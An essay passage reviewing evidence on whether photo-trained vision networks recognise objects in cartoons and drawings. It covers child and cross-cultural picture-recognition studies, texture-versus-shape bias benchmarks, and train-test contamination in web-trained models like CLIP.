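In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) asked whether people cope with altered images simply because they have seen so much. They tested 146 children aged 4 to 15, and nine adults. A picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, a noise pattern replaced it, and the child pointed to one of 16 icons on a laminated sheet. None of the pictures were cartoons. One group saw grey photographs with up to 35% of the pixels switched to black or white, and another saw photographs that a program had distorted to varying degrees. A third saw cue-conflict images, in which the children identified objects by shape, as adults do.

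The youngest children scored lower overall, mainly because they struggled with some categories even in clean photographs. Four- to six-year-olds recognised 36% of the undistorted clocks, and adults 97%. But the youngest children's accuracy relative to their own score on clean pictures was nearly as high as the adults'. The adult data come from only three people in each experiment.

Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images a child has taken in. They counted one new image a minute for their lowest estimate and one for every fixation, the brief pause between eye movements, for their highest. For a five-year-old who has been awake about twelve hours a day, this gives between 1.3 million and 200 million images. ImageNet has about 1.3 million, and networks trained on it did much worse than people on these distortions. The networks that did about as well as people, or better, had trained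 on 14 million to 3.6 billion images. By most ways of counting, the child has seen fewer images than these networks, though the highest estimate for the child exceeds the size of their smallest dataset.

Pixel noise is in one respect a better test of transfer than a cartoon, because few children have practised on it. A four-year-old in Bern, where Huber and colleagues recruited the children they tested, has probably been looking at picture books for years, so it remains open whether children recognise cartoons through transfer or through practice.

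### The objection from practice

Most adults have seen thousands of cartoons, and many learned the word "cow" from a picture book, with a parent pointing at the drawing. In machine-learning terms, their training data included labelled drawings. Their success on a new cartoon is therefore comparable to that of a network trained on both photographs and cartoons, and it is unfair to hold a network trained only on photographs to the same standard.

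Pajot and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, who were adults in Western countries, had seen geometric drawings before. Networks trained on billions of web images may well have seen them too, so Pajot and colleagues still think the comparison is meaningful. That seems right if the aim is to see how closely a network's perception resembles an adult's. But the comparison doesn't show whether a learner who has seen only photographs can recognise drawings, because the participants had already seen drawings and the networks probably had too.

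If a viewer recognises a cartoon cat, the cartoon contains enough information to identify a cat, even if the viewer has had practice with pictures. But that practice weakens the inference that anything that has learned the object from photographs should also be able to recognise it in a cartoon. Defending that inference requires evidence from people who have seen hardly any pictures.

### A child raised without pictures

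Hochberg and Brooks (1962), in *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, studied one boy from birth. He learned his words from toys and other solid objects, either plain or coloured part by part, like a doll's hair and dress. His parents generally kept pictures away from him and never named one in his hearing. He still saw some pictures, including a Japanese print in a room he often passed through, billboards along the highways, a decal of babies on his high chair and elves on his spinning top. Six times he came across a picture book or saw the label on a jar of baby food.

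By 19 months he was looking for pictures himself. He glimpsed a horse on the television in the next room and cried "dog". He also squirmed round in his high chair, pointed at the decal and said "baby". His parents could not ignore this for long, so the testing began. Hochberg and Brooks handed him 21 pictures on cards. In every case but one, he saw the outline drawing of an object before its photograph, so that he couldn't learn from the photograph what the drawing showed.

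Two judges who had not been in the room used tape recordings to work out which objects the boy was naming. They had heard him name the real objects, so they knew his pronunciation, and they knew the eight possible words, which included "car", "shoe", "dolly" and "key". They did not know the order of the pictures. They identified the line drawings from his answers far more often than expected by chance (p < 0.01), though the tapes were messy. Some of the "shoes" may have been the boy saying "thank you" for the card, and at one point he said his sister's name because she had walked in.

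He then had picture books for a month, still without anyone naming a picture for him, before a second test with new cards. This time he immediately called one drawing of a wire cube a box, but was unsure about another drawing of the same cube.

The boy Hochberg and Brooks tested is the closest human case to a model that has never trained on drawings, and his results support the usual argument. But he was one child with a handful of words, tested on familiar things. Hochberg and Brooks claim only that "at least one human child" can recognise pictured objects without instruction. They allow that a child who had never seen any picture might fail, though they think this improbable. The boy had seen a few pictures but had no names for them, so he was a little like a network with a few unlabelled drawings among its training images.

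Another difference from a photo-trained network is that he learned from solid objects, which he could pick up, turn over and watch as they moved. ImageNet consists of still photographs. His success shows that a learner can generalise from solid objects to drawings, but the network has to generalise from photographs. A child may learn where a shoe's edges are by handling it, which the network can't do.

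### Peoples with few pictures

Cross-cultural studies could show whether the boy was typical, but researchers have disagreed about what they show. Deregowski (1972), in *Pictorial Perception and Culture*, mentions a 19-month-old who recognised pictures, presumably the same boy, but concludes from experiments in Africa that perceiving pictures requires some form of learning. Kennedy (1974), in *A Psychology of Picture Perception*, questions the setting of those tests because some subjects expected job opportunities to depend on the results. Kennedy prefers a 1937 study by Nadel, in which Nigerian peoples with very different cultures had little difficulty with photographs. However, Nadel's Yoruba subjects were used to wooden images, so they knew about depiction even if photographs were new to them.

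Part of the disagreement is about which ability is being tested. Hochberg and Brooks complained that the only relevant study they could find, Hudson's of 1960, was about how people judge the depth of objects in pictures. A person can misjudge the distance between a drawn hunter and a drawn antelope and still recognise both. Pajot and colleagues cite Kennedy and Ross's 1975 study of how the Songe of Papua perceive outline drawings to support the claim that people can recognise objects in very simple drawings.

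People with little exposure to pictures mostly fail to recognise objects in at least one style, the two-tone image, which reduces a photograph to patches of pure black and white. Adults who are used to pictures recognise such an image effortlessly once they have seen the original photograph. Yoon (2011) found that preschool children generally could not, even with the photograph still in front of them. Simple instructions didn't help, but the children improved once the experimenters convinced them that the photograph and the two-tone image were the same physical object, transformed. Adults of the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people with little exposure to modern visual media, had similar trouble. Yoon suggests that the adult ability may come from long experience of a culture full of pictures.

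A cel-shaded render with two brightness bands, hard shadows and no outlines is similar to a two-tone image, so people may need practice to recognise what it shows. The same object with dark outlines is closer to what the boy recognised. There is therefore thin evidence that people with little exposure to pictures can recognise clear outlines of familiar objects, but it does not extend as far as two-tone images. None of these studies tested exaggerated proportions, such as a mouse with ears as big as its head.

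### What a test set needs from people

Since human recognition varies this much with style, the maker of a test set has to measure it for each image. An average can hide which images people miss. The 90% accuracy that Singer and colleagues found for sketches could mean that one viewer in ten missed each sketch, or that nearly everyone missed the same four. In the second case, a network that got those four wrong would be failing on the same images as people.

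The viewers should also have to name the object without help. The workers who checked ImageNet-R already knew which object to look for, and it is easier to agree that a picture shows a lighthouse than to come up with the word. The viewers should not see the photograph first, because even a glimpse of the original can help a lot, as it did for the adults in Yoon's study. A different group should name the photographs, to identify objects that people don't know in any style, such as the clocks that Huber's youngest children could not identify.

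To establish that an image is recognisable at all, researchers can let people look at it for as long as they like. A comparison with a network that passes each image through its layers once is fairer if people see the image briefly, followed by a mask, because they then have little time to work out what it shows. Huber and colleagues showed images for 300 milliseconds for this reason.

The answer options should match too, because they change how often a guess succeeds. With 16 icons a random guess is right 6.25% of the time, far more often than with ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Tests for small children often need fewer options. In Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective*, the child hears a name and picks the matching picture from a small array, with realistic images in one condition and silhouettes in another. If people guess at random whenever they don't recognise a picture, the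 share they really recognise is

*r* = (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

where *p* is their accuracy and *g* the chance of a lucky guess. A score of 50% then means that they recognised 33% of the pictures if there were four options, but 47% if there were 16. It is better still to give the network the same options. Huber and colleagues did this by grouping ImageNet's labels under the 16 categories on the children's sheet.

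The main score should exclude images that people can't name, and the test's maker should set the cut-off before running any model. Pajot and colleagues and Huber and colleagues both filtered their images by human success. Huber and colleagues kept only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. This is sensible, but the people who did the filtering can't also supply the human score. Suppose that 80% of people can name each of 100 cartoons, and that the maker keeps only those that ten out of ten viewers name. About 11 cartoons will pass by luck, and human accuracy on them will appear to be 100%, although a new group of viewers would name about 80% of them.

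## Which visual features survive a cartoon, and which ones models use

A network trained on photos might depend on information, such as fur, that is missing from a cartoon people can easily name. The argument's second premise is that such a network has not really learned the object. Applying this premise requires knowing what a given drawing keeps and what a given network uses, and researchers still disagree about what networks use.

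### What different drawings keep

Texture is a repeated surface pattern, such as fur or brickwork. Local shape consists of the contours and parts within a small region, such as an ear or the corner of an eye. Global shape is the object's overall outline and the arrangement of its parts. The boundaries between these are blurry, since a hundred bottles side by side look like a texture even though each bottle has a shape.

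The table gives a rough guide to what three kinds of picture keep of a photographed cat. Individual artists differ a great deal.

| | Texture | Colour | Local shape | Global shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-shaded image | Mostly lost | Kept, in simplified form | Mostly kept, with some new edges from hard shadows | Kept |
| Line drawing | Lost, unless the artist adds stripes or hatching | Lost | Kept wherever the artist draws a line | Kept if the drawing is accurate |
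| Exaggerated cartoon | Mostly lost | Often changed | Changed, for example when dots replace eyes | Proportions changed, order of parts kept |

All three lose most of the texture, so a network that relies on fur texture should fail on all of them. A network that uses local shape could do well on the first two and fail on the exaggerated cartoon, because a dot has little in common with a photographed eye. Only a network that uses the rough arrangement of parts, and tolerates large changes in proportion, should recognise the cat in all three. Results across several styles are therefore more informative than a score on one.

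### Cats with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to find out which features networks use. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Many researchers believed at the time that CNNs combine edges into parts, and parts into whole objects, but there was also evidence that they could still classify images with scrambled shapes and did badly on sketches.

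Geirhos and colleagues tested four networks and groups of human volunteers on 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle, clock and truck. The networks and volunteers also classified several altered versions of the photographs. Removing the colour made hardly any difference. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes of the objects, and they did worse still on drawings made by an edge filter.

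The networks may have done badly because they needed texture, or because they had never seen a silhouette or an edge drawing, since CNNs tend to do badly on any unfamiliar kind of image. The experimenters therefore wanted pictures that looked more like photographs but in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

The researchers collected 48 texture photographs, three per category. For animals, these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. For man-made objects, which often have no distinctive surface, they used crowds of the same object, such as rows of bottles. They kept only object and texture photographs that all four networks classified correctly. They used style transfer to combine the layout of an object photograph with the surface of a texture photograph. The 160 object photographs and 48 texture photographs allowed 7,680 combinations. From these, they made five images for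 each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these images, both cues belonged to the same category, so 1,200 had conflicting cues.

One picture shows a cat covered in elephant skin. ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence. Its next two guesses were an indri (a kind of lemur) and a black swan.

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

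shape bias = *N*_shape / (*N*_shape + *N*_texture)

*N*_shape is the number of conflict images that the viewer assigns to the shape's category, and *N*_texture is the number assigned to the texture's category. The formula excludes answers that match neither. Some later papers, such as *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, compute the score for each category first and report the median.

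Ten people classified the conflict images after being told there was no right or wrong answer. Their shape bias was 96%, compared with 43% for AlexNet, 31% for GoogLeNet, 22% for ResNet-50 and 17% for VGG-16. Another ten people, told to ignore shape and pick the texture, still gave many shape answers, apparently because they found the outline hard to ignore.

In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut object silhouettes out of texture photographs, such as a cat-shaped piece of elephant skin on a white background. People again favoured shape, but the networks favoured texture less strongly than in the main experiment. These images are hard to interpret, because a silhouette has no internal contours and a piece of a photograph of bottles contains parts of bottles. Still, the control suggests that the size of the texture bias depends partly on how researchers make the images.

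### What training on Stylized-ImageNet changed

The researchers then asked whether the bias came from the networks' design or their training data. They made Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, so a dog might get the brushwork of a seascape. Texture no longer predicted the label, but the outlines mostly survived. They used a different style-transfer method from the one behind the conflict images, so that a network could not score well on those images merely because it had been trained on that method's output.

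ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% after training on stylised images. The network's design therefore does not force it to prefer texture.

The accuracy figures are top-5, meaning an answer counts if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 92.9% on photographs and 16.4% on stylised images. The one trained on stylised images scored 79.0% on those and 82.6% on photographs. It had probably trained on photographs first, since according to an appendix the researchers started from networks already trained on ImageNet because this gave better results. The scores may therefore exaggerate how much better networks generalise from stylised images to photographs than from photographs to stylised images.

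They also tested BagNets, which are modified ResNets that can only combine evidence from small patches of an image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small for most recognisable parts, a BagNet reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. When trained and tested on stylised images, it reached only 10.0%. Small patches therefore contain enough information to label most ImageNet photographs, and ordinary training does little to make a network learn a cat's overall shape.

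Training on stylised images also made ResNet-50 more robust to noise, low contrast and most other distortions, though not to blur. Geirhos and colleagues credited this to greater reliance on shape, but their results are mixed. On a standard set of 15 kinds of corruption, where lower scores are better, the network trained only on stylised images, which relied most on shape, scored 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. A network trained on both ordinary and stylised images did best, with 69.3.

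Shape bias became a standard way to compare training methods. *Learning Dense Correspondences between Photos and Sketches* (2023) reports a shape bias of 20% for a small ResNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and 46% for the same design trained to match photographs with sketches. In *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025), networks trained on line drawings before colour photographs also relied more on shape. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks still mostly followed texture on conflict images made from a small version of ImageNet, while those also trained with guidance from language relied more on shape.

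### Adding a rival cue and removing one

Elephant skin on a cat gives a network a misleading cue, whereas a cartoon cat is missing a helpful one. A network can therefore do badly on one test and well on the other.

Suppose a network adds up evidence for each label. A cat's outline adds 4 points to "cat", and elephant skin adds 5 points to "elephant". The network labels the conflict image, which has both, "elephant", so its shape bias on such images is zero. On an outline drawing of a cat, "cat" still gets 4 points and no other label gets more, so the network can recognise the cat without texture, even though it relies on texture when the two cues conflict.

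The reverse can also happen. In a second network, the outline adds 2 points to "cat", elephant skin adds 1 to "elephant", and the look of ink on paper adds 3 to "comic book". This network follows shape on the conflict image but calls the cartoon a comic book. ResNet-50 often made the same mistake on ImageNet-D, so real cartoons can remove helpful cues and also add misleading ones, such as the textures of pencil strokes, halftone dots and blank paper.

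The conflict test measures which cue a model follows when two cues disagree. The cartoon argument depends on whether the remaining cues are enough for the model to recognise the object when texture is gone. Weakening one cue at a time, without adding a cue for another object, can test this more directly.

### Suppressing one feature at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) had twenty people and a range of networks classify 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories, along with four altered versions of each photograph.

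To remove colour, the researchers converted the photographs to grey. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. In its usual form, the weight of a neighbour is

*w* = exp(−*d*² / 2σₛ²) × exp(−*c*² / 2σ꜀²)

where *d* is the neighbour's distance from the pixel, *c* is the difference in colour, and the two σ values set how quickly the weight falls. Neighbours of a similar colour blend together, which smooths fur. Neighbours across a strong edge count for less, so the edge stays fairly sharp.

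They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, many of which still contain a whole ear or wheel. To disrupt local shape, they used a 6 × 6 grid, which has pieces about 37 pixels wide and cuts through most parts. Shuffling these smaller pieces also destroys global shape, so it tests the loss of both.

Each person saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask. They then chose from a grid of category names. Geirhos and colleagues had used icons instead of names, which may have biased people towards shape because icons show outlines.

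The table gives relative accuracy on the altered photographs, in per cent.

| | Texture reduced | Colour removed | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 100 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 92 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 95 | 94 | 62 |
| MobileNetV3 | 76 | 86 | 80 | 22 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93 | 97 | 95 | 65 |
| ViT | 92 | 98 | 93 | 64 |
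| CLIP | 95 | 98 | 96 | 76 |

With basic training, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture but only 28% when the researchers shuffled small pieces of the image. The pieces still contained all the fur, so shuffling should have made little difference if the network identified cats by fur alone. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs mainly use local shape, and that the conflict images made this reliance look like a preference for texture. Their conclusion would also fit Piekniewski's cut-up cat photograph if the pieces kept some local shape.

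People also did worst on the small pieces, but kept 76% of their accuracy. Modern training, which runs longer and alters the training images in more varied ways, brought ResNet-50 much closer to human performance without changing its architecture. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, came closest.

Weaknesses in the experiment make 80% and 28% less comparable than they look. The bilateral filter left about half of the texture by the researchers' measurements, while shuffling into a 6 × 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. A network may tolerate losing half the texture and still fail when all of it is gone, as in an outline drawing. The photographs were also mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with especially high confidence, and these probably contain more evidence than the network needs. On the full set of ImageNet classes, the network kept on average 62% of its accuracy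 with reduced texture and 24% with shuffled small pieces. Local shape still matters more, but the loss from reduced texture is no longer small.

Shuffling also leaves visible seams. To measure their effect, the researchers drew the seams over unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone cut the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, while real shuffling cut it to 7%, so the seams explain only part of the loss. The seams also interrupt contours, so part of their effect may be a loss of local shape.

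The averages also hide differences between objects. Losing local shape did relatively little harm to recognition of zebras, corn, spider's webs and stone walls. Recognition of alligators, stingrays and bath towels depended unusually heavily on texture. A cartoon style that removes texture should therefore reduce a network's accuracy more on alligators than on teapots.

Burgert and colleagues did not test cartoons, so the following is an inference. A filtered photograph of a cat keeps most of its local shape, with the eyes, ears and whiskers in place and their edges sharp. An artist who redraws the cat may turn the eyes into dots, merge the toes and replace each ear with a triangle. If a network mainly uses local shape, it should cope better with the filtered photograph than with the redrawn cat, even when both have equally little fur texture. ResNet-50 kept far more of its accuracy on ImageNet-Cartoon's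 filtered photographs than on the collected art in ImageNet-R, but that rough comparison is only weak support. A cleaner test would compare redrawn and filtered versions of the same photographs, matched for how much texture they retain.

### Faults in the conflict images

Two features of the conflict images may explain why the basic ResNet-50 followed texture in them, even if it mainly uses local shape. Burgert and colleagues point out that a texture made from rows of clocks contains local shapes, such as clock hands and round faces. Some of the "texture" answers may therefore have been responses to shape. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole picture, so the elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat. A CNN that adds up evidence across the image therefore gets much more evidence for the elephant than for the cat.

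In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) removed the texture from the background of the test images and kept it on the object. This raised ordinary networks' shape bias as much as training on stylised images had raised it on the standard test. The networks were unchanged, so a large part of the score must depend on where the texture is.

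Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a broader critique in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They argue that style transfer separates shape from texture badly, because a network's internal features determine what counts as each. They also found that one cue often overwhelms the other. In one image, a texture of clocks completely hides a bear's outline.

To check how clear the cues were, they asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images. People got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. The researchers also measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

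κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the proportion of pairs of people who give the same answer for an image, and *P*ₑ is the proportion that would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.73 for shape but 0.29 for texture, so people often could not agree on what the texture was. This makes it hard to say that a network which chose the texture had made a mistake, or that people who ignored the texture strongly preferred shape, since they may not have recognised the texture.

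Restricting the answers creates another problem. An ImageNet network chooses from 1,000 labels, but the conflict test counts only the selected categories. Suppose a network's first three guesses for a cat shape with dog fur are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog". If the test looks only at cats and dogs, the network gets credit for recognising the cat's shape, even though its real answer is "rabbit". With all labels allowed, ordinary CNNs named the shape on an average of 4% of conflict images and the texture on 21%. With restricted labels, these figures rose to 20% and 30%.

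The shape-bias formula also doesn't measure how often a network recognises either cue. Suppose two networks each classify 1,000 conflict images. The first names the correct shape on 80 and the correct texture on 20, so its shape bias is 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8. The second names the correct shape on 800 and the correct texture on 200, so its shape bias is also 800 / (800 + 200) = 0.8. The first network recognised neither cue in 900 of the images, so it would probably do worse than the second on cartoons. A network's shape bias can also rise because it has become worse at recognising textures, even if it hasn't become better at using shape.

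### A separate score for each cue

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, in which shape and texture appear in separate images. It has 6,000 images in 20 categories, ten with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry or cheetah. To make the shape images, a program finds the object, blurs its inside and draws the remaining contours as white lines on black. To make the texture images, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them. In a study with 66 people, kappa was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

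The score for shape is

shape sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1/*r*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of shape images and *r*ᵢ is the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking for image *i*. An image contributes 1 if the correct label comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/100 if it comes hundredth. Texture sensitivity works the same way on the texture images. A network can score high on both, or low on both, which the older ratio could not show.

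The ratio can be misleading, because a network with a high shape bias can still be poor at recognising drawn objects. On the old conflict images, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 22% and a strongly adversarially trained one has a shape bias of about 74%. But on the new contour drawings, the adversarially trained network has the lower shape sensitivity, 0.43 compared with 0.56 for the ordinary one. This fits the poor accuracy of an adversarially trained network on ImageNet-R.

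The new scores also suggest that architecture and training both matter. The table gives sensitivities for some networks trained on ImageNet.

| | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ViT-B | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CMT-B | 0.89 | 0.62 |

BagNet-9, which sees only tiny patches, recognises textures well but contour drawings hardly at all. ViT-B is a vision transformer, in which every image patch can exchange information with every other from the start. Swin-B and CMT-B first combine information from nearby patches, and Kim and colleagues credit this step for their better use of shape. They caution against comparing CNNs with transformers, because the transformers were trained with more kinds of image alteration. That caution seems justified,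 since modern training alone moved ResNet-50 from 0.56 to 0.83, past ViT-B. Burgert and colleagues found a similar improvement with different images.

Among networks with the same architecture, those with higher shape and texture sensitivity also tended to be more accurate on ordinary photographs. The same pattern held for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images. Both showed a clear preference for shape on REFINED-BIAS, though OpenCLIP's results on the older conflict images were inconsistent. So the old description of networks as texture-biased fits networks with basic ImageNet training much better than it fits these larger models.

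The new benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, also has limits. Its makers tested it partly by checking whether it showed more use of shape after training methods they expected to have that effect. It did, while the suppression test by Burgert and colleagues mostly did not, but this supports REFINED-BIAS only if the expectation was right. The result also depends on the choice of objects. When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive categories, none of the shape-focused training methods produced a significant shift. The high human agreement comes partly from choosing objects that are easy to identify by one cue, such as hourglasses by shape.

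### Can texture reliance explain a failure on cartoons?

The best evidence that reliance on texture can contribute to models' failures on drawings comes from changing how a network is trained. Singer and colleagues raised VGG-16's accuracy on drawings from 14% to 50% by training it on stylised photographs. The drawings followed the photographs' contours, so changed proportions cannot explain why the ordinary network failed. In *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that a network trained to rely more on shape was more accurate across 17 sets of unfamiliar images. These gains would be surprising if texture reliance had nothing to do with such failures.

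Training on stylised images discourages the use of texture, but it also shows the network many pictures that don't look like photographs, so the network may simply become more tolerant of odd images. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that stylised training can improve robustness without the help of shape bias. After this training, VGG-16 still missed half of the drawings.

Measured shape bias also doesn't reliably predict success on such images. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared networks with the same architecture but different training. Among those without adversarial training, shape bias correlated only moderately with accuracy on images that lack ImageNet's textures. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, networks with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate. Given the faults of the conflict images, the limited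 correlation could mean that texture reliance matters less than people thought or that shape bias measures it badly.

The likely cause of a network's failure depends most on the type of cartoon. If a network recognises an object in photographs but not in an accurate outline or flat-shaded render, the missing texture is a plausible cause, and so is the unfamiliar look of the picture. In an exaggerated cartoon, the artist has changed the texture, the local shape and often the proportions, so blaming texture for the failure is a guess. For networks with basic ImageNet training, altered local shape may be a better guess, since disrupting it harmed their performance far more than halving the texture did.

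An experimenter could separate these causes by putting the features back one at a time. They could start with a cartoon cat that the network fails to recognise, and paint realistic fur on it without moving any contour. If the network now recognises it, the missing fur probably mattered. If it doesn't, they could replace the dot eyes and triangular ears with realistic ones, and test the cartoon with and without the fur. They would also need to add fur to cartoon teapots, to check that the network isn't labelling everything furry as a cat.

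The second premise does not apply to every object. A cheetah and a leopard have similar outlines, and a person who tells them apart by their spots can still know what a cheetah is. Honeycomb is almost entirely texture. For objects like these, using the surface pattern is part of knowing the object, so a drawing without that pattern is a poor test. The premise is much more plausible for teapots, hourglasses and cats in general, whose shape identifies them even when the surface changes. Basic ImageNet training does not guarantee that a network will use shape, because the network can label most photographs correctly without it.

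## Whether the style was really absent from training

The third premise is that the model never trained on the test style. This is plausible for networks trained on ImageNet. But most strong image models are now trained on web images, including many cartoons, and they do far better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet-trained networks. Either web training teaches a model to recognise objects in unfamiliar styles, or the model had already seen these styles in training.

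### The scores that need explaining

*Perception Encoder* (2025) reports scores of about 96.5% on ImageNet-R for the two strongest openly available encoders it tested. (An encoder is the part of a model that turns an image into features.) Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IronViT*, tested five smaller encoders under one protocol, and all five scored between 93% and 96% on ImageNet-R and between 68% and 76% on ImageNet-Sketch. The table compares some of these models with two older ones. The figures for CLIP come from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*

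| Model | Training images | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million, from ImageNet | 76.1 | 36.1 | – |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (2021) | 400 million, from the web | 63.4 | 69.2 | 42.3 |
| PE-core L (2025) | 5.4 billion, from the web | 83.5 | 95.2 | 73.4 |
| PE-core G (2025) | 5.4 billion, from the web | 85.4 | 96.5 | 76.5 |
| SigLIP2-g-opt (2025) | 10 billion, from the web | 85.0 | 96.6 | 77.4 |

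The newest models score higher on ImageNet-R than on photographs only because ImageNet-R has 200 fairly distinct classes and the photographs have 1,000. The 2021 CLIP was 13 points worse than ResNet-50 on photographs but 33 points better on renditions, so its success on renditions can't come from being better at photographs.

The web-trained models in the table classify images without a trained readout, by comparing the features of an image with those of a short caption for each class and choosing the class whose caption fits best. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples for the test. The term can be misleading, since the model may have trained on thousands of captioned drawings of lighthouses.

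A model can score highly on art without training on captions. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an encoder trained on images without captions. With the encoder frozen and a new readout trained on ImageNet photographs, the model scored 91.1% on ImageNet-R and 71.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. The same procedure gave 92.2% and 71.9% for PE-core G. The paper reports these results under the heading "Domain Generalization from ImageNet", but only the readout was trained on ImageNet, and the encoder's training images may have included many drawings.

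A readout trained on photographs seems to reduce accuracy on art. With such a readout, PE-core G's accuracy rose from 85.4% to 89.3% on ImageNet photographs but fell from 96.5% to 92.2% on ImageNet-R. SigLIP2 shows the same pattern. These comparisons are only suggestive because the figures come from two papers whose procedures differ in other ways.

*Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) describes ImageNet-R as a way to study how networks trained on ImageNet generalise out of distribution. The description is fair for those networks, but whether a test set is out of distribution also depends on the training data, so ImageNet-R may be quite an ordinary test for a model trained on the web.

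### Removing near-copies of the test images

Training data can spoil a style test in two ways. Suppose the test includes a pencil sketch of a Labrador. If the training data contain the same sketch, even cropped or resized, this is sample contamination. If they contain other pencil sketches, of any subject, this is style contamination, which the papers call domain contamination. Deleting every copy of the Labrador sketch fixes only the first problem.

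Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues looked for test images in LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They found near-copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, or over 1,500 sketches, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. These are too few to explain most of CLIP's success.

They then looked at training images that were merely similar to the test images. To measure similarity, they ran each image through a CLIP encoder and compared the resulting lists of features, **u** and **v**:

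similarity = **u**·**v** / (|**u**| |**v**|)

A similarity of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and the images then usually share both content and style. CLIP was more accurate on sketches that had closer matches in LAION. Its accuracy was 35% for sketches whose closest match had a similarity of 0.38, and as high as 69% for sketches with a near-copy. This doesn't prove that the matches helped, because common objects drawn in a common way have closer matches and may also be easier to recognise.

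So the researchers removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M with duplicates removed, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they found the closest image in ImageNet and deleted every LAION image that was closer, so that LAION had nothing more similar to the test image than ImageNet did. For example, if the closest ImageNet photograph to the Labrador sketch had a similarity of 0.6, they would delete a copy of the sketch at 0.97 and another Labrador sketch at 0.8, but keep a sketched kettle at 0.4.

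For ImageNet-Sketch, this meant deleting 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total, and CLIP's accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, it meant deleting 5.7 million images, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. An ImageNet-trained network as good at photographs as the retrained CLIP would be expected to score only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches contribute to CLIP's success but can't be the main reason for it, and credited the scale and diversity of the data.

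This left the question open. A model tested on a sketched kettle may have trained on millions of sketches of other things, which would have given it plenty of practice with pencil lines and blank paper. The researchers acknowledged that sketches of other animals and objects remained in the data, and that removing the whole style would take a nearly perfect style classifier. They also doubted that anyone could draw the boundary fairly. For example, it isn't obvious whether a tattoo, or a photograph of a mug with a small drawing on it, counts as a sketch.

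### Removing the whole style

A year later, several of the same researchers built the classifier anyway. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) first defines a rendition by its texture. An image that preserves fine-grained texture is "natural", even if it has a watermark or a fake background. An image with flat or simplified texture is a "rendition". Images with elements of both, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, are "ambiguous", and so are images that are mostly text.

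The rule suits the cartoon argument, but it has odd consequences. A high-quality computer render counts as natural, and a blurry photograph can count as a rendition if it has lost enough texture.

One of the researchers then labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M by correcting a rough classifier's suggested labels in batches of 25. Two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote matched the original label on 93% of them. This figure probably overstates agreement between independent annotators, because the first annotator's vote seems to have counted towards the majority.

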